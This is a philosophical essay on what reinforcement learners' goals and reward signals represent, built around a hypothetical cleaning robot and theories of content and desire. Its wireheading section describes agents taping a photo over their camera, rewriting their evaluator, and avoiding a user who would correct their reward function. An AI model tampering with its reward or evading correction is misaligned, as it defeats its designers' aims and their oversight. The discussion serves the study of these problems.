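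Paul Christiano, a researcher known for work on training AI systems from human feedback, disagrees in the comments on Turner's essay. He argues that if a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to do better than a policy of trying to complete the task, so training will tend to favour the reward-seeking policy. Steve Byrnes answers that an agent may come to want to complete the task first, while completing it and getting reward still coincide. If the agent can foresee that trying other sources of reward would change what it wants, it may avoid them, and training would then never reinforce them. Lukas Finnveden finds this plausible if task and reward diverge only when an agent seizes control of the reward, but less plausible if small gaps between them, such as the hidden dirt, are always present.

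### Two things called a goal

Butlin and these essays mostly use "goal" for different things, which accounts for much of the apparent conflict between them. Butlin explains an agent's actions by their contribution to reward, while the essays deny that agents generally aim at reward. For Butlin, a goal provides a standard that applies to a system's outputs because of how it learned to produce them. Mikulik is interested in an objective inside the policy that guides what it does in new conditions, and Turner in what the agent would choose if the task and the reward required different actions. The maze agent that goes to red objects is doing badly by the standard set in training, but it may be doing very well by the objective inside its policy. Both descriptions can be true, and anyone who wants to predict where the agent will go next needs the second.

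A teleosemanticist can't settle the matter by giving each side its own sense of the word, because teleosemantics bases the content of the inner objective on its history of selection. Papineau agrees with Mikulik that selection by one standard can produce a desire for something else. But Papineau holds that what is desired must be one of the effects that explain why the desire was selected, whereas Mikulik would look for the objective in the agent's behaviour or learned algorithm.

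Suppose the company trains two robots on floors without hidden dirt, rewarding one according to the camera and the other according to the true state of the floor. The rewards would be the same in every episode, and the robots could finish with identical weights. They would then have the same objective by either of Mikulik's methods, but on Millikan's theory only the second robot's concept would be about floors.

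## Success, satisfaction and the wireheading agent

A chicken that once felt ill after eating a certain kind of caterpillar may avoid that kind afterwards. In *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927), the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggests that the chicken in a sense believes the caterpillars are poisonous. Avoiding them is "useful if, and only if, the caterpillars were actually poisonous", and Ramsey thinks this might be what makes the avoidance a belief about poison. If the caterpillars are harmless, the chicken misses a meal and its belief is false.

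Ramsey set this kind of belief aside to discuss beliefs that people put into words, but later philosophers turned his suggestion into a general theory called success semantics. This theory derives a state's content from what the state would help an agent achieve, while teleosemantics usually derives it from what earlier states achieved. Success semantics therefore seems to imply that the states of two robots with identical weights have the same content, even if the company rewarded the robots for different things.

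### Whyte's principle

In "Success Semantics" (1990), Jamie Whyte applied Ramsey's idea to all beliefs. He proposed that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, for any desire, the action caused by the belief and that desire will fulfil the desire. Someone who believes that the cookies are in the cupboard will go there if they want to eat one or hide them from a child. Both actions succeed only if the cookies are in the cupboard, so that is what the belief represents.

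The principle takes it for granted that we know what would fulfil each desire. One could add a matching principle for desires, on which a desire's fulfilment condition is whatever its actions would bring about if the beliefs behind them were true. But the two principles together say very little, as the cleaning robot shows. Suppose it mops the visible floor because of its goal and a state of its model. Here are two interpretations:

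- The goal is a clean floor, and the state is a belief that mopping the visible floor will leave the whole floor clean.
- The goal is a "clean" reading, and the state is a belief that mopping the visible floor will produce one.

Both interpretations obey both principles, because on each, the mopping achieves the goal whenever the belief is true. Choosing between them requires an account of at least some desires that doesn't mention the content of beliefs.

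### What ends a desire and reinforces the action

Whyte offered such an account in "The Normal Rewards of Success" (1991). It covers only what Whyte called basic desires. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, gives a more formal version, using "satisfaction condition" for what is here called a fulfilment condition. In slightly plainer words, an outcome G fulfils a desire D if and only if:

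1. D causes some action A, A causes G, and G makes D go away.
2. D's going away makes D more likely to cause A in future.

Someone who wants chocolate goes to the fridge and gets some. The desire goes away, and next time they are more likely to go to the fridge.

The second condition improves on Bertrand Russell's 1921 theory, which held that what a person wants is whatever makes the desire go away. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that this would imply he had wanted a punch in the stomach if he wanted an apple and the punch took away his appetite. *Desire and Satisfaction* (Shaw 2019) quotes the objection, and Chandler makes the same point with a glass of sour milk that puts a hungry person off food. Neither experience would encourage anyone to repeat it.

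Whyte recognized that the account still goes wrong in two ways. Suppose Prema wants to have some cherries and a friend slips a few into her handbag without her noticing. She now has what she wanted, but the desire doesn't go away. Or suppose she wants to eat real cherries and somebody sells her convincing fakes. The desire goes away and she will probably return to the same stall, but she hasn't had what she wanted. Whyte therefore held that a basic desire is for whatever would have both effects under normal conditions.

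"Normal" can't mean the conditions in which only fulfilment has these effects, because that would be circular. It can't mean the usual conditions either, since an agent could usually be mistaken. Whyte answered that an outcome fulfils a desire if it would still have both effects however much the agent's perception improved. If Prema could taste the difference, the imitation cherries wouldn't end her desire.

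Anandi Hattiangadi objected that nobody can say what counts as an improvement without assuming something about what the agent wants. Whyte could reply that any new ability to tell things apart is an improvement. But a much finer palate might make Prema want only cherries of a certain acidity, and the test would then reveal a new desire instead of the one she started with.

The robot raises the same difficulty. Suppose it has a cleaning drive that keeps it mopping until G becomes active. If it could see the whole floor, it would no longer stop while there was still dirt hidden from it, which suggests that the drive is for a clean floor. But the company could instead make the robot better at monitoring its own camera, so that it could tell a real "clean" reading from a fault that activated G. That would suggest that the drive is for a reading. Whyte needs a reason to prefer the first improvement,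 and that reason can't assume that the robot wants clean floors.

Shaw understands "normal" biologically. A desire to eat ends normally when food ends it through the mechanisms that make people feel full, and not when a pill erases it. Shaw distinguishes a desire's ending normally from its content being true. Someone with an insatiable appetite may be eating, as they wanted to, while the desire continues. Shaw isn't trying to derive content from the way desires end, but Whyte could use the idea to do so. The drawback is that the normal way for the robot's drive to end would presumably depend on its training, so robots with identical weights could again have different goals.

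### From basic desires to other desires

A person who wants to be cremated is dead by the time the desire is fulfilled, so fulfilling it cannot be what makes the desire go away. Whyte proposed to explain such desires in stages. Basic desires determine the truth conditions of the beliefs they combine with, and those beliefs then determine what would fulfil the remaining desires.

Chandler argues that this can't work. Suppose Ana has a basic desire for chocolate and believes that the chocolate shop is next to the undertaker's. This belief can help us work out what her desire to be cremated is for only if it combines with that desire. It does, since it would guide her when she went to make the arrangements. But Whyte's principle for beliefs covers *any* desire that the belief could combine with, so we can't apply it to Ana's belief until we know what would fulfil her desire to be cremated, which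 is what the belief was supposed to help us work out.

Chandler also doubts the rule for the remaining desires, because true beliefs at least sometimes guarantee much more than the agent cares about. If all the robot's predictions are true, its plan may lead to a clean floor, a "clean" reading and a wet mop, and the rule doesn't determine which of these the robot wanted.

A later repair starts with states simpler than a desire for cherries, such as an itch, thirst or a liking for a certain taste. These sensory inclinations are for internal states of the agent, such as the experience of a cherry-like taste. That experience ends the inclination and reinforces the action whether or not the agent believes it is occurring, so the account no longer needs "normal conditions". Someone who thinks they crave genuine cherries might find that imitations satisfy them just as well, and conclude that they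 only wanted the taste. The repair then assigns content to perceptions by how they combine with these inclinations alone, to further motives by how they combine with those perceptions, and so on. This seems to answer Chandler's main objection, because the content of the first layer of perceptions no longer depends on desires such as Ana's wish to be cremated.

For the robot, however, the repair makes the most basic goal internal. The state that ends the drive is the "clean" reading, or perhaps the activity of G itself. The floor is only something the robot perceives and can use to produce that state. An agent that cares whether its cherries are genuine must also represent what causes its experiences, and nothing in the robot's training required it to learn to do this.

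### Obstacles nobody thought of

Robert Brandom pointed out in 1994 that true beliefs don't guarantee success. Someone may be right that the cookies are in the cupboard but find the door locked. Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way, so the locked door makes one of their beliefs false.

Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, argues that this reply fails on either definition of the extra belief. If it is a belief that people need in order to be motivated, the objection is that they need only lack the belief that something will stop them, and they often try things that they think might not work. If it is whatever belief would guarantee success if it were true, the principle is true by definition and explains nothing.

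González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, thinks the charge of emptiness is too quick, because one can compare different actions that share a belief. Someone who believes that the water in a pot is boiling might use it to cook pasta or to calibrate a thermometer. Rotten pasta would spoil only the cooking, and enough salt in the water would spoil only the calibration, so neither obstacle bears on what the belief means. But very low air pressure would spoil both, so comparing these two actions cannot rule it out. A third action might rule it out, but some further obstacle could affect all three, and an agent is disposed to perform only so many actions. This difficulty is worse for animals and young children, and worse still for the robot. If its representation of dirt leads only to mopping, comparing actions cannot determine whether the representation means "there is dirt here"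 or "there is dirt here and the mop works".

Nanay's own version drops the guarantee of success and doesn't cover beliefs. It applies only to "pragmatic representations", the states that directly guide an action, such as a representation of an apple's distance and weight. Nanay argues that these states aren't beliefs. People who have got used to throwing a basketball while wearing distorting goggles miss the basket when they first take the goggles off, although their beliefs about where it is haven't changed. On Nanay's account, a pragmatic representation represents the condition that makes the action it guides more likely to succeed, regardless of what else is in the agent's mind.

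González de Prado Salas replies that too many conditions raise the probability of success. A frog in the Northern Hemisphere is more likely to catch a fly if the fly is in the Northern Hemisphere too, but the frog's visual state isn't about hemispheres. Choosing the condition that raises the probability most doesn't help. Suppose a frog represents only that a fly is somewhere in a region with three equally likely positions. It aims at the middle, where it would catch a fly 80 percent of the time, but it would catch a fly on either side only 10 percent of the time. The probability of success is about 33 percent if the fly is in the region and 80 percent if it is in the middle, so the rule implies that the frog represents the fly as being in the middle. Adding "and there is no gust of wind" would raise the probability further, so the content would again include the absence of unforeseen obstacles.

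Nanay's account also depends on already knowing what counts as success for an action. This is easy to specify for grasping an apple, but it is the point in dispute when a robot covers its own camera.

### When the robot forces the reading

Suppose the robot tapes a photograph of a clean floor over its lens. The camera reads "clean", G becomes active and the drive ends. If this happens during training, reward follows and the robot becomes more likely to do it again. Both of the effects in Whyte's account have occurred, and the floor is still dirty. If the drive was for a clean floor, it is satisfied but unfulfilled, like Prema's desire after the imitation cherries. (Shaw would not call it satisfied, because it didn't end in the normal way.)

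This seems a natural description of wireheading, but it depends on clean floors being what *normally* ends the drive. A different robot might receive its reward as an input and have a drive that ends only when the reward arrives. A clean floor ends this drive by producing reward, and so does a break-in at the reward program. Since reward ends the drive every time, with or without a clean floor, there is a good case that the drive is for reward. If so, the break-in fulfils the robot's drive, even though it cheats the company.

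The timing of the tampering also matters. Suppose one robot finds the photograph in its first training episode, tapes it over the lens every time and never learns to mop. Another finds the photograph only after the usual 10,000 episodes. The table shows how taping is judged under three ways of deciding what normally ends the drive.

| What counts as normal | Robot that tampers from the first day | Robot that starts after training |
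|---|---|---|
| What the drive's ending depended on in training | The photograph, so taping fulfils the drive | A clean floor, so taping only satisfies it |
| What would still end the drive if the robot saw much better | Unclear, because no clean floor has ever ended it | Probably a clean floor, so taping only satisfies it |
| What is present every time the drive ends | A "clean" reading, so taping fulfils the drive | A "clean" reading, so taping fulfils the drive |

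The top right-hand verdict assumes that training favoured the floor over the reading. Papineau's theory would roughly support this for visible dirt, but Millikan's would not. So saying that the robot "only" satisfied its drive isn't evidence that its goal was about floors, because that description already assumes an answer to what the goal was about.

If the second robot goes on learning, each taped episode reinforces the taping, and after another 10,000 episodes the photograph will have ended the drive more often than clean floors did. On a historical account of what is normal, the drive may by then have become a drive for something that the photograph provides. The photograph would then fulfill the drive, though it did not when the robot first used it, and no single episode would have made the difference.

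If the company freezes the weights, nothing the robot does can be reinforced, so on a strict reading of Whyte's account it has no basic desires. A defender could say that its desires depend on what would reinforce its actions if learning resumed. But that would depend on how the company then assigned reward, which seems the wrong kind of fact to determine what the robot wants now.

Some wireheading also doesn't fit the account because it doesn't seem to end the desire. Everitt and colleagues mention experiments from the 1950s in which rats could press a button to stimulate the brain's pleasure centre, and soon forgot to eat and sleep. The stimulation reinforced the pressing but apparently didn't end the urge to press. Similarly, no amount of reward would stop an agent that seeks as much reward as possible. Whyte's conditions suit hunger, or a robot's goal of returning to its dock, better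 than they suit the goal of maximizing a quantity. The reward theory of desire drops the requirement that the desire go away and instead builds on the connection with reward and learning.

### Scoring the future and seeking a high score

Whether a robot has a reason to tamper also depends on how it uses its evaluator. The cleaning robot uses its current evaluator to score the predicted results of each plan. Another robot might predict the score its evaluator will give after each plan and choose the plan with the highest predicted score. The two would ordinarily behave alike, because mopping the floor leads to a high score either way.

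Suppose a clean floor scores 1 and a dirty one 0, and the robot can rewrite its evaluator to score everything 10.

| Plan | Score from the present evaluator | What the evaluator will read afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mop the floor | 1 | 1 |
| Rewrite the evaluator and leave the floor dirty | 0 | 10 |
| Tape a photograph over the lens | 0 if it scores predicted floors, 1 if it scores predicted readings | 1 |

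The robot that seeks a high future reading rewrites its evaluator, but the robot that scores plans with its present evaluator doesn't, even though it can foresee that doing so would produce a reading of 10. It is like a person who refuses a pill that would make them delighted with a dirty house.

Everitt and colleagues make this contrast precise with causal influence diagrams. A square stands for an agent's decision, a diamond for what it tries to maximize and a circle for anything else that matters. Arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a diamond. The diagrams can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists.

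Let S<sub>t</sub> be the state of the world at time t, and let Θ<sub>t</sub> be the settings of the reward function at that time. A standard agent maximizes the sum of its future rewards R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>t</sub>). Its action now can change the later settings, and those settings affect its later rewards, so there is a path

action → later settings → later reward

and the agent may have a reason to tamper with the settings. An agent that uses its current reward function at time k maximizes the sum of R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>k</sub>) instead. The settings Θ<sub>k</sub> were already in place before it acted, so no arrow leads to them from its action. The later settings no longer affect the score directly.

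They can still affect it indirectly, by changing what the agent does later. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function starts out rewarding rocks and penalizing diamonds. The agent can visit a user who corrects the function, or step on tiles that change it. The best strategy depends on the design:

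- A standard agent changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds bring reward, and then collects both.
- An agent that uses its current reward function, and foresees that a corrected function would change its later choices, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that uses its current reward function, but plans as though that function would guide all its later actions, neither avoids the user nor changes the settings. It ends up collecting diamonds.

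Scoring the future with the agent's present evaluator removes the incentive to inflate the score but can leave an incentive to protect the evaluator from correction. Removing both incentives requires the agent to ignore a fact about its own future. The result also depends on assumptions, such as that nobody else reacts to the agent's reward function. If others did react, the agent might change its reward function to convince them that it would cooperate.

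None of this stops a robot from tampering with its inputs. If the reward function works from observations, there is another path:

action → how the camera shows the world → observation → reward

An agent that uses its present reward function can still gain from false observations, because even a fixed function gives them a high score. In a hypothetical example from Everitt and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. The cleaning robot would have a similar reason to use the photograph if its evaluator scored predicted readings. An agent that needs the same camera to navigate has some reason to keep it clear, but that reason disappears if the reward function has its own camera.

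The third row of the table of plans therefore depends on what the present evaluator's scores are about, which the design alone doesn't determine. Basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the floor helps only while the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that represents 90 percent confidence in one state of the world, and 10 percent in another, as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, the model might use (0.1, 0.9) to represent the same beliefs. A reward function that still interpreted the numbers the old way would then reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed.

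The analysis concerns agents that maximize the quantity their designers wrote down. The cleaning robot learned its evaluator through training and never receives its reward, so the diagrams show what the robot would have reason to do under each design, but not which design training has produced.

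## What reward and value signals themselves represent

The cleaning robot never receives its reward, but many learners contain an estimate of reward or a signal derived from it, and animals seem to produce the reward itself. Haas points out in *The Evaluative Mind* (2023) that nobody designs an animal's rewards. The animal somehow has to turn the taste of an apple into a reward. When an agent contains a signal of this kind, we can ask what that signal represents, just as we can ask what G represents.

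### Four things called reward

People use the word "reward" for at least four things:

- the outcome, such as a piece of cheese or a clean floor
- the number R that the learning algorithm receives
- the learned estimate of the reward still to come, written V and usually called value
- the prediction error, written δ, which measures how far the estimate was out

Temporal-difference learning connects the last three. It uses the same kind of error as the Atari system, but to correct estimates for states rather than for actions:

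δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

As before, γ is the discount for delay. The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then finds cheese, which gives a reward of 1. Suppose α is 0.5, there is no discount, and nothing of value follows the cheese, so V(s′) is 0.

| Trial | Estimate at the sound | R | δ | New estimate |
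|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, cheese | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2, cheese | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3, no cheese | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.375 |

The estimate and the error changed between the first two trials, while the cheese and the number stayed the same. Each correction is smaller than the one before, as Starkweather and Uchida explain for a related model of animal learning, so if the cheese had kept coming, the estimate would have approached 1 and the error 0. A neuroscientist who reports that a brain signal "represents reward" might therefore mean that it represents the cheese, the number, the estimate or the error, which behave differently.

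The algorithm can also update its estimates before the outcome arrives. In an example that Haas borrows, a forecaster predicts on Monday that there is a 90 percent chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday lowers this to 60 percent. The forecaster can adjust Monday's estimate for similar weeks in future before Saturday comes. Similarly, once the mouse has learned about the sound, the sound produces a positive error when it comes unexpectedly, before any cheese appears.

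### Shea on the prediction error

Monkeys' brains seem to contain a signal like δ. In experiments from the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues gave monkeys juice about a second after a cue such as a sound or a flash of light. Once the monkeys had learned what the cue predicted, their dopamine neurons fired more after the cue but not after the juice. The neurons also fired more when juice came without the cue, and less when the predicted juice didn't come. This firing matches the pattern of a prediction error rather than that of juice or pleasure. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, researchers generally agree that prediction errors drive learning but disagree about how the brain computes them.

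Nicholas Shea argues in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014) that a reward prediction error signal is about another representation. His test is whether the content of that other representation is part of the signal's own correctness or fulfilment condition. For example, a remark that the price on a tag was lower last week is a metarepresentation because it concerns the tag's content, whereas a remark that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer concerns only its form.

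Shea thinks δ is what Millikan calls a pushmi-pullyu representation, which has both descriptive and directive content, and that both contents pass the test. The descriptive content is that the agent's estimate of the average reward for an action differs from the current feedback by a certain amount. The directive content is that the estimate be raised or lowered in proportion to that difference.

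This reading fits the mouse example. On the second trial, the estimate was 0.5 and the feedback was 1, so a δ of 0.5 was correct and the estimate needed to go up. A simpler reading, on which δ means only that there is more cheese than usual, fits less well. Cheese had followed the sound on both trials, so there was no more of it than usual, and δ would count as wrong even though it corrected the estimate as it should. Shea's reading also explains how the signal could be wrong. If noise in the mouse's brain had raised δ from 0.5 to 0.8, the signal would have misrepresented the gap between feedback and estimate, and the estimate would have risen to 0.9 instead of 0.75.

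The exact wording of δ's content matters, though. Suppose cheese follows half of the sounds and the estimate has reached 0.5, the average reward. The next δ will still be either 0.5 or −0.5. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* summarizes Shea's view as the claim that δ indicates the estimate's inaccuracy. On that reading, δ would be wrong here whether or not the cheese came, because the estimate is accurate. Shea's own formulation avoids this problem because it says that δ indicates a difference between the estimate and the current feedback. The directive half of the content, to revise the estimate, is still a little odd, since carrying it out makes an accurate estimate inaccurate.

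This doesn't make zero prediction error the mouse's goal. A mouse that never gets or expects cheese has no prediction errors, but it still hasn't got the cheese it is after. And because the prediction error δ is about the estimate, we can't fully explain what δ represents until we explain what the estimate represents.

### What the estimate is about

Radical enactivist philosophers hold that a person can chase and grasp a swirling leaf without representing it. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues reply in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (2021) that reinforcement learning explains such actions with representations, although these are not percepts. A value estimate represents the expected outcome of an action. It succeeds by helping the agent maximize reward, not by describing the world correctly. An agent that also has a model to predict the results of its actions can evaluate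 actions it has never tried.

They seem right about what the estimates are for, but an estimate can also be inaccurate. If the cheese stops for good while the mouse's estimate is still 0.75, the estimate is too high. This makes value look like a descriptive state that influences behavior through the rule that the agent chooses the action with the highest estimate. It is therefore harder to say which part of such an agent is its goal than in the cleaning robot, where the evaluator plays that role.

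Rusanen and colleagues also hold that the agent's model represents the future states of a "synthetic" environment, meaning the set of states in the algorithm's formal specification, and not real hands and leaves. On this view, the robot's predictions are about floors only if its specification includes a variable for floors. But a network that learns from pixels forms its own variables, and the specification doesn't determine what those are about. Rusanen and colleagues accept that in real tasks the synthetic environment often has to correspond well enough to the physical one, so a critic could argue that the model represents the physical one.

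The same gap between a formal description and a machine affects their claim that an agent can't directly manipulate its reward. The formalism rules out such manipulation by design, because an agent that could set its own reward would treat whatever happened as maximally rewarding. But the reward program is also software on a computer, and a robot might be able to break into it.

### The reward theory of desire

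The reward theory of desire offers a way to deny that an agent wants reward just because it chooses by value and value is an estimate of reward. Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly hold that to desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, which means being organized so that representing the thing as present helps produce a learning signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire describes Schroeder's version as developing a proposal by Dretske.

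Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, repeats the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who matches his partner's step. The partner smiles, Juan's brain releases a positive learning signal, and he becomes more likely to step that way again. According to the theory, Juan wants the smile, or more likely the approval it signifies, and not the learning signal. The signal makes his state a desire, and the representation that triggers the signal makes it a desire for approval.

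The theory also distinguishes desires from mere tendencies. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds, although he gets no pleasure from doing so and can give no reason for it. If desires were just dispositions to act, he would want the radios to be on. The reward theory implies that he doesn't, as long as a radio being on produces no learning signal in him.

A review of Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that addictive drugs stimulate the dopamine signal directly, so taking them can make desires for them grow out of control. The addict's desire is still for the drug rather than the dopamine.

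However, the theory relies on some other account of content, because it assumes that Juan's brain represents a smile without explaining why. If the state that triggered his learning signal were about a pattern of light on his retina, the theory would imply that he wanted that pattern. So the theory can't determine whether a robot wants clean floors or "clean" readings. It can only rule out the inference that the robot wants reward because reward trained it.

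Pober thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong part of the reward system. The system computes both the reward the agent is receiving and the reward the agent expects, and they identify desires with states of the part that computes received reward. In one of Pober's examples, Marge is disgusted by the idea of eating frog legs, but she tries them out of politeness and loves them. In another, Homer remembers a chocolate bar from childhood, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but it is far too sweet. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that Marge had wanted frog legs all along and that Homer didn't want the bar. Its defenders can reply that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do.

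A better argument is that a desire has to get someone to act before they have the thing they desire, whereas received reward comes only afterwards. On Pober's revised theory, a desire for something is the reward system's expectation that it will be rewarding. Arpaly and Schroeder object that desires, unlike expectations, are neither true nor false. Pober sees no reason why a desire couldn't represent something truly or falsely, which would make it partly descriptive, like a value estimate.

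### What is left once training ends

Some philosophers find the reward theory hard to accept because it implies that a creature unable to move or feel could still want sunny weather. The same implication makes the theory easier to apply to machines, since they could have desires without bodies or feelings. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan concludes that actor-critic learners can plausibly have desires. These learners have an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates future reward, and they use prediction errors to adjust both.

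A learner of this kind has a reward system only while it is learning. The table shows what happens to the parts of a robot that has both a critic and the evaluator G.

| Part | During training | After the company freezes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reward program | Issues reward after a "clean" reading | Does nothing, or no longer exists |
| Critic | Estimates future reward | May still produce estimates, but nothing corrects them |
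| Evaluator G | Scores predicted results | Still scores predicted results |
| Actor | Carries out plans and changes with each update | Carries out plans but no longer changes |

On the original theory, the reward program is the best candidate for the part that constitutes something as a reward, but it was never part of the robot. The camera reading went to the program without passing through G, so the robot's own concept of a clean floor didn't drive its learning even during training. If anything had a desire in Schroeder and Arpaly's sense, it was the robot and the reward program together. This problem doesn't arise for animals, because an animal's reward system is part of its brain.

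A defender could point out that people keep their desires under anesthesia. Schroeder and Arpaly identify a lasting desire with the way the reward system is organized, which Pober compares to a light bulb that is still there when the light is off. This reply helps if the company has only paused the updates, but not if it has deleted the reward program, because then that organization no longer exists.

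Pober's version fits a frozen robot no better, because it identifies a desire with a readiness to produce learning signals in response to cues such as the robot picking up its mop, and the frozen robot no longer produces any. A critic that the company leaves in place still predicts reward when the robot picks up its mop. One could identify the desire with that prediction alone, but then learning would no longer be what makes something a desire.

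That leaves G, which still guides the robot's plans but drives no learning. The reward theory implies that a frozen robot pursues clean floors, or "clean" readings, without desiring them. This is hard to accept, because a person who lost the ability to learn from reward would presumably still want lunch. Anyone who does accept it still has to explain what the robot is pursuing.

### Reward as a satisfied goal or as evidence

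de Font-Reaulx thinks the trouble comes from asking reward to do two jobs. It has to be simple enough to update an animal's value estimates from birth, and it has to be what the animal is ultimately trying to get. Nativists identify reward with innate signals that food, sex and injury trigger. These could do the updating, but love and science would then be only ways of getting more of the signals, and the ideal life would consist of pressing a button that produced them.

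On the goal-based view, reward is the satisfaction of goals that the agent has acquired, such as proving a famous conjecture or seeing one's children flourish. Haas describes a version by Juechems and Summerfield, on which people set themselves targets, like a thermostat's, and reward is a by-product of computing how far they are from those targets. This explains why someone might not want to press the button. But de Font-Reaulx objects that the view leads to a regress. Acquiring a new ultimate goal looks like learning, and learning needs something to aim at, which an ultimate goal was supposed to provide.

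The regress is serious only if the agent itself has to aim at something while it acquires a goal. The cleaning robot didn't need an earlier goal, because its training algorithm adjusted G according to R. Someone who thinks all reward is the satisfaction of the agent's own goals can't give this answer, because the reward that formed G can't have been the satisfaction of a goal that didn't exist yet. Innate goals could start the process, but we would still have to explain how a person gets from wanting food to wanting a proof for its own sake.

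de Font-Reaulx's own proposal, called evidentialism, is that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind represents and tries to maximize. Light on the retina updates a person's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the distance and not the light. Reward signals supposedly update value estimates in the same way. Someone who wants a donut and then reads that it has 600 calories may want it less, although no new reward has arrived. On this view, a rational agent has no reason to manufacture reward, because that would be like creating an optical illusion to fool itself.

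The analogy with sight assumes a solution to the distance problem. De Font-Reaulx shows that, in simple cases, temporal-difference learning leads to accurate estimates of basic value if the signal is right on average. If basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal tracks sugar, the estimates are inaccurate. In both cases, though, they come to match the expected signal. One could describe the sugar-loving agent as wrong about health or right about sugar, and the learning rule is the same either way. It doesn't help much that de Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its effect on motivation and allows that nothing in the world may correspond to it. For example, someone might devote their life to holiness even if there is no such property.

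*Pleasure and Desire* gives this role to adaptive value, which is more definite. But the closest thing to adaptive value in the robot's training was reward, so the same approach might imply that the robot's value signals are about reward after all.

Evidentialism also doesn't rule out wireheading as firmly as de Font-Reaulx suggests. Cohen and colleagues' idealized agent also treats reward as evidence, and they expect it to tamper with its reward. If de Font-Reaulx's agent gave enough weight to the hypothesis that it should maximize the reward number itself, reward obtained by tampering wouldn't be misleading evidence.

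The donut example suggests a test for a robot that can predict its reward. The company could tell the robot that there is dirt under the sofa and that the reward program will ignore this dirt, as it always has. If the robot then lowers its estimate for stopping early while still expecting the same reward, the estimate isn't simply an estimate of reward. If the estimate doesn't change, it may be about reward, or the robot may just not care about dirt that the camera can't see.

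## Whether training history, present use or human intention fixes the function

Philosophers developed theories of function mainly for animals, which get their functions from natural selection and learning. The cleaning robot has a training history too, but it is also a product. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists several views of what gives an artifact its function, including the intentions of its designers, the practices of its users, and its history of selection and use.

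These views can imply different functions for a single network. Suppose the company designed the robot to get the whole floor clean, but the training program rewarded "clean" readings. The company then sells the robot to a letting agent, who uses it only to make flats look clean in photographs.

| What fixes the function | What the robot is for | It leaves dirt under the sofa | It tapes a photograph over its lens |
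|---|---|---|---|
| Training history | "Clean" readings | Success | Success |
| Company's intention | A clean floor | Failure | Failure |
| Letting agent's use | A floor that looks clean | Success | Failure |

The conclusion drawn from training history is based on Millikan's theory. Under Papineau's theory, the standard for success would probably be a floor with no visible dirt, so taping the photograph over the lens would count as a failure.

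### Robust and stabilized outcomes

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines history with a requirement about how a system behaves. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant conditions. A ball that constantly shakes will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but this isn't robust in Shea's sense, because the ball does the same thing whatever happens around it. An outcome is stabilized if producing it in the past did at least one of these things:

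- helped systems of that kind to survive and reproduce
- made the system more likely to produce it again, through learning
- helped an individual organism to stay alive

Shea calls an outcome a task function if it is both robust and stabilized. An inner state gets its content from the relation to the environment that helps explain how the system performs such a function.

Clean floors and "clean" readings both seem to be robust outcomes, since the robot can start in different rooms and take different routes. Shea chooses between the steps in a chain by asking which of them contributed directly to stabilizing the behavior. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm contributes, but only getting the grape does so directly. The reward program checked only the reading during the robot's training, so the reading seems to correspond to the grape.

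Shea also lets deliberate design take the place of stabilization. Engineers could build a robot that finds its way to a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up. Feedback would never reinforce blowing itself up, but that would still be the robot's task function. By the same rule, the cleaning robot has the function of producing clean floors. Shea then sets design aside, because a designer's intentions already have content.

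So the cleaning robot has two task functions that can conflict. Shea accepts conflicts of this kind in animals. A rat that learns to press a lever that stimulates its own reward centres acquires new task functions, although they are bad for its survival and reproduction. Shea regards the resulting content as genuine but marginal. What the rat has learned conflicts with functions based on evolution and survival, while what the robot has learned conflicts only with the company's design.

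### Swampman

Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman example is a challenge for any theory that relies on history. Swampman is a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. A replica of Nora would ask for tea and drink it. But its inner states didn't come from selection or learning, so on a historical theory it doesn't want tea, or anything else. Butlin similarly accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent.

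Shea supports the historical verdict with a simple machine that moves along a line, stops at a point T, and returns to T if someone pushes it away. An earthquake in an engineer's workshop threw the machine together. If a random change now makes it stop somewhere else, has it gone wrong, or does it have a new target? Nothing about the machine answers that question. But suppose there is a power source at T and the machine has already recharged there. Its visits to T then help to explain why it is still running, and stopping somewhere else is a failure. Shea admits that this argument relies on intuition. It also suggests that Swampman wouldn't lack content for long. (Strictly, Shea's clause about survival covers only organisms, so the machine would have to learn something from recharging too.)

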